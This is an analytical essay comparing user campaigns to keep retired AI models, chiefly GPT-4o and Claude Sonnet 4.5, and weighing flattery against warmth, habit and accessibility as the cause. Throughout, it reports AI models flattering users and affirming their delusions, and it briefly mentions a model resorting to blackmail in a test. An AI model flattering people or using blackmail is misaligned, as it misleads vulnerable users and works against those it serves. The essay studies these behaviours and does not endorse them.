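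GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy, o4-mini 8.80 and GPT-5-mini 8.83, and these differences could be due to chance. The models differed more in safety. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding advice it shouldn't give (9.28 against 9.70). In the conversation about self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis score dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy.

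That conclusion is much too strong. Keeman and Keeman describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but OpenAI lists a larger model, gpt-5-main, as GPT-4o's successor, with the mini version taking over when a user reaches a usage limit. The system prompt also told every model to "be warm", which would tend to hide any difference in their warmth without that instruction. Average scores were near 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences. The scoring software belongs to the first author's company, and the researchers had not yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. The software counts validation as part of empathy and has no measure of sycophancy, so a model could earn a high empathy score partly by flattering people.

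The study suggests that a newer model can sound about as caring as GPT-4o when told to, but it doesn't explain very well why users thought otherwise. Keeman and Keeman propose that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so it occasionally produced an exceptional one that people remembered. But its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores of o4-mini varied more than either, yet users didn't publicly mourn that model. Keeman and Keeman respond that o4-mini was mainly for developers, but ChatGPT subscribers could also select it until February 2026.

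The crisis scores suggest a simpler explanation. Someone who writes that she can't face another week of her job and gets a helpline number may well find the reply cold, however kindly it is worded.

### Does training for warmth make a model flatter people?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how making five models warmer affected their answers. (Ibrahim and Hafner also worked on the experiment in which people chose between three chatbots.) The team took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the five models, including an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions questions about general facts, medicine,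 common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The originals were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Except for the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply made them less capable.

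Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to sound cold. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So warmth, or something that came with it, seems to have caused the errors.

But the warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate people's feelings may learn to validate their beliefs too. The experiment shows that this way of making a model warm also makes it more sycophantic, but not that a friendly manner without the validation would have the same effect.

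Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied that the main cause was the training data. They fine-tuned three small models on conversations from the same source, with either warm replies or the original replies unchanged. Training on the unchanged replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. On questions about common falsehoods, for example, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% with both. They argue that training on long chats harms a model whatever their tone, because the chats are so unlike the tests' short questions.

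This is a useful control because Ibrahim and colleagues had no version with unchanged replies. But it doesn't account for the cold versions, which did fine after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues also trained on almost ten times as many conversations, and their models are all far smaller than the ones that received cold training. Most of the harm may come from unsuitable data in small models and from warmth in large ones.

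Their results are even less informative about sycophancy. Before any fine-tuning, the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time, so warmth could hardly make them worse. Shi and colleagues did find a drawback to warmth on a test of honesty under pressure. Models they had trained to be warm about everything scored 7 to 29 points lower than models they had trained to vary their tone with the subject, warm for emotional support and firm where users wanted agreement.

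FIGS offers better evidence that warmth and honesty can go together. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, not including GPT-4o, with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages. Under an ordinary system prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to provoke it. Seven of the eight nearly always acknowledged the user's feelings.

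A prompt that put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failures of acknowledgement rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Another prompt, which asked for firm judgements and proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy failures to 8.2% without making acknowledgement worse than it was at baseline. Three other models improved in much the same way. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt by hand to suit their own scoring rules, so the result shows what is possible rather than what developers can usually expect. Acknowledging someone's feelings is also much less demanding than matching GPT-4o's charm.

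Training may be able to do something similar. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made models both warmer and safer. The researchers estimated the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to warmth and to compliance with unsafe requests. If the two directions nearly coincide, pushing a model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance. They overlapped heavily in one Llama model but only a little in models from Mistral and Qwen, even before fine-tuning. Compliance with unsafe requests isn't flattery, but the result suggests that the link between warmth and other habits varies from model to model.

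So a developer can probably build a warm model that flatters people less. GPT-4o's defenders, however, want to keep an existing model. They could try to reduce its flattery with a system prompt, but OpenAI says that prompts have less effect than further training. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on GPT-4o mini, and the best still left it sycophantic on 89% of the test questions. Further training might work better, but in May 2026 campaigners asked OpenAI never to update GPT-4o again. Agreeing would preserve the flattery along with the warmth.

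### OpenAI's attempts to make GPT-5 warmer

Later in August 2025, OpenAI tried to give users the warmth without the flattery. It announced that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. Users would notice "small, genuine touches" such as "Good question", and internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained how praising what people type differs from sycophancy. This is a fair objection, because a model that says "Good question" to everyone praises many ordinary questions.

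Some people disliked the change for that reason. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in responses. OpenAI faced some users who found GPT-5 too cold and others who thought it was becoming sycophantic again.

Kirgis and colleagues recount that in October, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality "more like what people liked about 4o". It would use "a ton of emoji, or act like a friend" if the user wanted. GPT-5.1 came out the next month, and OpenAI later cited the new personalities and controls when it retired GPT-4o.

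Campaigners rejected these warmer models as well. Keeman and Keeman record users calling GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless" in early 2026. In Duchesne and Xu's follow-up survey, no respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 found it an adequate accessibility aid. The warmer models did seem to satisfy some users, though, since the mood on Reddit improved after GPT-5.1.

One explanation is that the new models still weren't warm enough. OpenAI called the August changes "subtle". Emoji and phrases like "Good question" are the easiest parts of a friendly manner to copy, but GPT-4o's admirers tend to mention its humour, its spontaneity and its sense of what they meant. An enthusiasm setting can make replies more excitable without making them funnier. Routing may also have reduced warmth by switching to a more cautious model in the conversations where it mattered most. If this explanation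 is right, a model with GPT-4o's humour and attentiveness should win over many campaigners even if it often disagreed with them.

Critics of the campaign are more likely to think the missing element was agreement. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Adam Newgas wrote that OpenAI "reduced sycophancy, and got a ton of complaints", and compared the company to a cigarette maker that has discovered what its product does. (He also thought OpenAI had botched the launch, leaving users with tighter limits and worse models.) This explanation fits the August update well, which added friendliness, held sycophancy steady by OpenAI's own measure, and didn't win the campaigners back. It also fits the experiments in which people felt better understood by a chatbot that took their side. Someone used to that may find a reply cold because it disagrees with her, even if its tone is friendly.

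But "agreement" is too broad a term. GPT-5 was still praising people in October, so a lack of compliments is an unlikely reason to reject it. The larger change was that it joined in less with users' theories and stories. Some people will have missed having a chatbot confirm their delusions, and others a good partner for improvising fiction. Other users, like the subscriber whose fictional quarrels kept ending in apologies, found GPT-5 too agreeable, so they can't have wanted GPT-4o back because it agreed with them more.

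It is also possible that no new model could have replaced one that people already knew, whether as a companion or a tool. This explanation is hard to refute because it predicts that campaigners will reject whatever OpenAI offers.

Routing provided an accidental, partial test in September 2025, when some users were talking to GPT-5 while the screen still showed "GPT-4o". Many of them noticed and complained, which would have been unlikely if they cared only about having the model they knew and couldn't tell the two apart. Other users or a label on the reply may have alerted some of them, but others described a change in the replies themselves. For those users, at least, GPT-4o's behaviour mattered as well as its identity, and they might have accepted a new model that behaved more like it.

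## Whether users also fight for models not known for flattery

If users fight to keep models because the models flatter them, they should fight hardest for the most flattering models and protest little when less flattering ones are retired. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have retired enough models since August 2025 to allow a rough comparison.

If users fight to keep a model that doesn't flatter them, then such campaigns can happen without flattery, but flattery could still have driven the campaign for GPT-4o.

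Complaining also takes less effort than campaigning. Almost any change to ChatGPT produces a few days of angry posts, but far fewer people will draft a petition, start a forum or protest outside an office with paper cranes.

### Complaints over o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6

Some users missed the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI removed along with GPT-4o in August 2025. They had grown fond of what Platformer called "the o3 persona". Willison noted that their old o3 chats now opened in GPT-5-Thinking. The technology site Techzine reported that OpenAI later brought back o3, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini after complaints.

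o3 seems to have flattered people much less than GPT-4o did. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a test by the researcher Sam Paech, which uses simulated conversations much like those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. GPT-5 grades the replies. A model loses points for flattering the user or affirming delusions, and gains them for contradicting harmful claims or calming things down. GPT-5 and o3 came top, with safety scores above 86 out of 100. Paech called GPT-4o a "glazer", slang for someone who lavishes praise.

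So people can miss a model that seldom flatters them. But the complaints about o3 don't appear to have grown into anything like #Keep4o, even when OpenAI retired o3 for good on 26 August 2026, after the 90 days' notice that The Decoder reported. This is what we would expect if users fight for models because of flattery. But o3 probably also attracted people with hard problems, who would have had little reason to campaign once a newer model solved those problems better.

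Altman admitted in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5, and Android Authority's *ChatGPT is retiring this beloved legacy model in June* shows that GPT-4.5 had admirers. OpenAI withdrew it on 27 June after 30 days' notice, and again no movement comparable in size to the GPT-4o campaign seems to have followed. This counts somewhat against the idea that good prose was the main reason for that campaign. However, only paying subscribers could use GPT-4.5, and OpenAI had restored it only for those on the Pro plan, so many people who write with ChatGPT may never have tried it.

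The newest complaints concern GPT-5.6, which OpenAI will retire on 23 December 2026. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026), a Spanish news report, describes users protesting on X about losing their favourite model. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that fans consider the replacement inferior, and quotes the complaint "this is painful". These reactions came within days of the announcement, so it is too early to tell whether anyone will organise.

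GPT-5.6 has admirers too, although it comes from the line of models that GPT-4o's defenders called cold and soulless. OpenAI changed the models' personality several times between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, so the later model may have been more likeable, but some of its admirers may just have got used to it. If some users mourn every popular model when it is retired, then only the size and persistence of the campaign for GPT-4o need a special explanation.

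### The campaign for ChatGPT's old voice

In August 2025 OpenAI also announced that it would retire Standard Voice, the older of ChatGPT's two voice modes. Standard Voice read a text model's replies aloud. The newer Advanced Voice was faster and more expressive, and users could interrupt it.

Many ChatGPT users preferred Standard Voice to Advanced Voice. A Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* had used a voice called Cove for over a year and described it as "calm, neutral, consistent", but thought Advanced Voice sounded like a melodramatic stage actor. Some protesters organised through a Reddit forum, an account on X and a petition, *Keep ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Original Voices PERMANENT*, which collected 663 signatures. OpenAI had planned to remove Standard Voice on 9 September, but announced that day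 that it would stay for the time being because it was "special to many".

Defenders of Standard Voice gave nearly the same range of reasons as defenders of GPT-4o. In the forum thread *Concern: Retirement of Standard Voice leaves users without workable alternatives*, a user objected that the new mode couldn't run the custom actions that whole workflows depended on. A poster in *Please don't retire standard voice* called the loss of its psychological support "a humanitarian concern". In *Advanced voice versus standard voice*, one person said they were "in the grieving state" and another offered to pay extra. TechIssuesToday, a technology site, attributed the petition to a desire for speed, predictability and control as well as to nostalgia.

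Users could prefer the calm voice of Standard Voice without wanting flattery, but the two modes also gave different answers. Users complained that Advanced Voice was generic and superficial, and those who missed the fuller answers of Standard Voice might also have missed the compliments in them. Still, the user with the broken workflows probably didn't want to be charmed, since they asked OpenAI for a "Plain Mode" that would read out GPT-5's replies with no added style.

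The reprieve is due to end after 15 months, on 11 December 2026, when OpenAI plans to remove both Standard and Advanced Voice. That will leave only a mode called Live, which OpenAI says nearly all users have already adopted. TechRadar's *'I'm beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me'* calls both old modes "beloved" and describes the protesters as a small but very vocal group. A year earlier, a user had called Advanced Voice "flat and robotic", but some users are now apparently upset to lose it. These may be different people, OpenAI may have improved the mode, or a year of daily use may have made people fond of it.

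Complaints about Google's Gemini models are less organised. The forum user who missed the wit of Gemini 2.5 thought its successor was too compliant, so at least this user wasn't asking for a model that agreed more.

### The campaign for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best example of a model that users organised to keep even though it lacked a reputation for flattery like GPT-4o's. In late 2025, Anthropic tested it by having another Claude model play a user across dozens of messages, while a third model graded the conversation. Sonnet 4.5 and two sister models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions than Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had already considered good on these measures. On Petri, a public version of the test, they were less sycophantic than every competing model Anthropic tested.

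People still organised to save Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by May 2026, 1,195 had signed the petition *Anthropic: Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status*. The petitioners describe themselves as writers, disabled users and others who are tired of companies catering to programmers. The person who wrote the petition has a traumatic brain injury and finds Sonnet 4.5 the best model for turning scattered thoughts into coherent ones. "This is not about emotional dependency," they write, "this is about functional collaboration." The petitioners ask Anthropic to keep the model permanently, even if only for paying customers, or to release it as open source. #Keep4o campaigners had made much the same demands of OpenAI.

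In a second petition, *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5*, campaigners are much more open about attachment. They quote a woman in hospital, unable to use her legs or receive visitors, who wrote that the model had encouraged her "to fight every day" and was "a great companion".

The campaigners also argue from research by Anthropic, which reported in April 2026 that it had found 171 patterns of activity inside Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "calm", the model stopped resorting to blackmail in a test. The campaigners infer that affectionate users strengthen the same patterns, and that the outcry over the model's retirement shows how well it was behaving. That doesn't follow, because nobody measured the patterns in those users' conversations. People can also grieve for a model that behaves badly, as critics of GPT-4o would point out.

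Many of the people who wanted to keep Sonnet 4.5 had romantic or friendly relationships with chatbots. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* reports that users shared a petition for the model on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. One user there called it the closest alternative to models they had already lost and wrote, "I haven't stopped grieving." GPT-4o was among the lost models that users named.

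The two campaigns therefore overlap. Someone who lost GPT-4o and then fought for Sonnet 4.5 had found at least a partial replacement, which many GPT-4o campaigners say is impossible. If Anthropic's tests are right, Sonnet 4.5 flattered people much less, which would support the view that attachment matters more than praise to at least these users.

But Sonnet 4.5 may have flattered people more than those tests suggest. Anthropic also had its models take over real conversations partway through from older Claude versions. Sonnet 4.5 appropriately changed course 16.5% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, and says that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. The campaigners reply that the test penalises the warmth they value. The scores are hard to interpret because Anthropic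 hadn't selected conversations that had gone wrong, so some may have needed no correction.

Figures from ordinary use also give some reason for doubt. Anthropic studied Claude conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked for personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage Willison quotes. These figures cover Claude as a whole, so they don't show how sycophantic Sonnet 4.5 was. But a user who treats the model as a companion is more likely to talk about such subjects than about office work.

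### Did the petitions delay Sonnet 4.5's retirement?

The campaigners say Anthropic removed Sonnet 4.5 from the menu in its app around 6 March 2026 without an announcement. They accuse it of breaking its promise of 60 days' notice. IBTimes UK reported that some users could still select the model, which left people unsure whether the removal was a retirement or a fault.

The campaigners also say that Anthropic announced the model's deprecation in mid-May, but *Model deprecations*, the company's record of API retirements, lists no announcement then. It shows that Anthropic told developers on 30 September that Sonnet 4.5 would leave the API, and removed it 61 days later, on 30 November. The record covers the API and not the app, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic owed app users the same notice in March.

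The petitioners had asked Anthropic not to retire Sonnet 4.5 before 29 September, the earliest date it had given. The model stayed in the API for two months longer, probably because of the notice period rather than as a concession. Anthropic gave notice about a year after the model's release, and it did the same with Opus 4.5, which it launched in November 2025 and will remove on 22 January 2027.

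### Why Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3

Anthropic made an exception for an older model, Claude Opus 3. It gave developers notice in June 2025 and formally retired the model on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and to developers on request.

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls the model "beloved by many users" and describes it as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. It also praises the model's honesty and says Opus 3 was the company's best-aligned model when it came out in 2024. Much of this resembles what people say about GPT-4o, including the claim that Opus 3 could seem to have an "uncanny understanding" of what interested a user. That impression could come from attentiveness or from agreeing with the user, and the announcement doesn't report a sycophancy score for Opus 3.

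The Sonnet 4.5 campaigners say that Anthropic kept Opus 3 because of community feedback. Anthropic mentions users' affection for the model, but also its value to researchers and the company's own uncertainty about whether AI models have interests that matter morally. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter because the model's answers in a "retirement interview" expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how hard users fought. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, since the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running.

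### Comparing the campaigns

| Model or feature | Protest | Reasons its defenders gave | What the company did | Evidence about flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Movement lasting over a year; 23,930 signatures on the main petition | Companionship, writing, accessibility, choice | Restored it once, then removed it | Sycophantic by OpenAI's own account |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Several petitions; 1,195 signatures on one by May 2026 | Creative work, accessibility, companionship | Removed it from the API after 61 days' notice | Low in Anthropic's simulated conversations; mixed elsewhere |
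| Standard Voice | Petition with 663 signatures; its own forum | Calm sound, fuller answers, workflows, comfort | Kept it for 15 months; removal due 11 December 2026 | Depends on the text model behind it |
| o3 | Complaints | Its persona | Restored it, then removed it a year later | Among the lowest on Spiral-Bench |
| GPT-4.5 | Expressions of affection | Its prose | Removed it after 30 days' notice | No score comparable with GPT-4o's |
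| GPT-5.6 | Complaints in the first days | Better than its replacement | Removal due 23 December 2026 | No score comparable with GPT-4o's |
| Claude Opus 3 | Affection from users and researchers | Its character | Kept it for paying users | No score comparable with GPT-4o's |

The largest campaign by far was for the model best known for flattery, as the flattery view predicts. But the next largest was for a model that did very well on its maker's sycophancy tests, and one of the others was for a voice.

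Signature counts don't measure how strongly each model's users felt. GPT-4o's main petition has about twenty times as many signatures as the one for Sonnet 4.5. Given ChatGPT's 800 million users, it's quite possible that more than twenty times as many people had used GPT-4o, in which case Sonnet 4.5's users were more likely to sign. GPT-4o's petition also had much longer to collect signatures.

### Can anyone rank these models by flattery?

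A proper test would need a sycophancy score for every model on the same scale, and existing tests differ on which models flatter most. On Spiral-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 scored below GPT-4o, which surprised even a researcher at OpenAI. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a results page for another test, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy rate of 34%, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1 and 53% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 ranks below all three. If those figures were a good guide to flattery, and flattery explained users' attachment, I would expect the vigil to have been for GPT-4.1. Wizwand only collects benchmark results, so I wouldn't put much weight on this one, but it shows how much the ranking depends on the test.

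Syco-bench offers a likely explanation. It tests four behaviours separately: siding with the user against a friend, adopting the user's opinions, preferring an idea because the user had it, and playing along with delusions. A model's score on one is only weakly related to its scores on the others, so a chatbot might always take the user's side in a dispute and still firmly reject the user's delusions.

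A common test would also need the right version of each model. In February 2026, OpenAI's API stopped offering the version of GPT-4o that people knew from ChatGPT, and Anthropic's API no longer offers Sonnet 4.5. So outside researchers can no longer run a new test on both, although Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their services.

### Other reasons GPT-4o had the largest campaign

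Besides its flattery, GPT-4o differed from the other models in having been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, which gave far more people time to build habits around it or unintentionally form a relationship with it. If one user in ten thousand becomes deeply attached to whatever model she uses, the most people will grieve the default model's retirement, even if it flatters no more than the rest.

The number of users can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also had a vast number of users as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI retired it on the same day as GPT-4o, in February 2026, and its users held no vigil. But GPT-5 had been the default for only about three months, and many people had disliked it from the start. It was also less sycophantic than GPT-4o, so the comparison fits the flattery explanation as well as it fits a preference for a warmer or more familiar model.

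The sudden removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 probably made the protest worse. Users of Sonnet 4.5 also started petitions after it disappeared from the app, which campaigners say happened without warning. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 and o3 in 2026 with one month's and three months' notice respectively, and users protested less. Notice gives users time to save their chats and try other models.

GPT-4o's defenders had also won once before. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, a Reddit user quoted by TechRadar wrote, "We brought 4o back last time. We'll bring it back again." Petitioning must have seemed more worthwhile to someone who believed it had already worked. The main petition had almost 21,000 signatures by mid-February, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*.

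Comparing GPT-4o with o3 removes two of these differences, because OpenAI withdrew both models abruptly on the same August day and restored both after complaints. Only GPT-4o gained a lasting movement, so a sudden loss followed by a victory isn't enough to create one. GPT-4o must have had something else, and the candidates include its much larger audience, its warmth and its flattery.

The #Keep4o campaign also influenced the one for Sonnet 4.5. The first Sonnet 4.5 petition urges Anthropic not to repeat OpenAI's mistake with ChatGPT, and some people who wanted to keep Sonnet 4.5 had already lost GPT-4o. Without #Keep4o, they might have grieved privately and never thought of a petition. The Sonnet 4.5 campaign is therefore weaker evidence than an independent campaign would be.

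Anthropic's next retirements may allow a slightly fairer comparison. Opus 4.5 leaves the API in January 2027, and Haiku 4.5, which is still available, will presumably follow. Both belong to the same generation of Anthropic models, but Haiku was much more willing to change course in Anthropic's test with older conversations. If users protest because they miss flattery, there should be more protest over Opus. But Opus is also larger and more capable, so its users would have other reasons to miss it.
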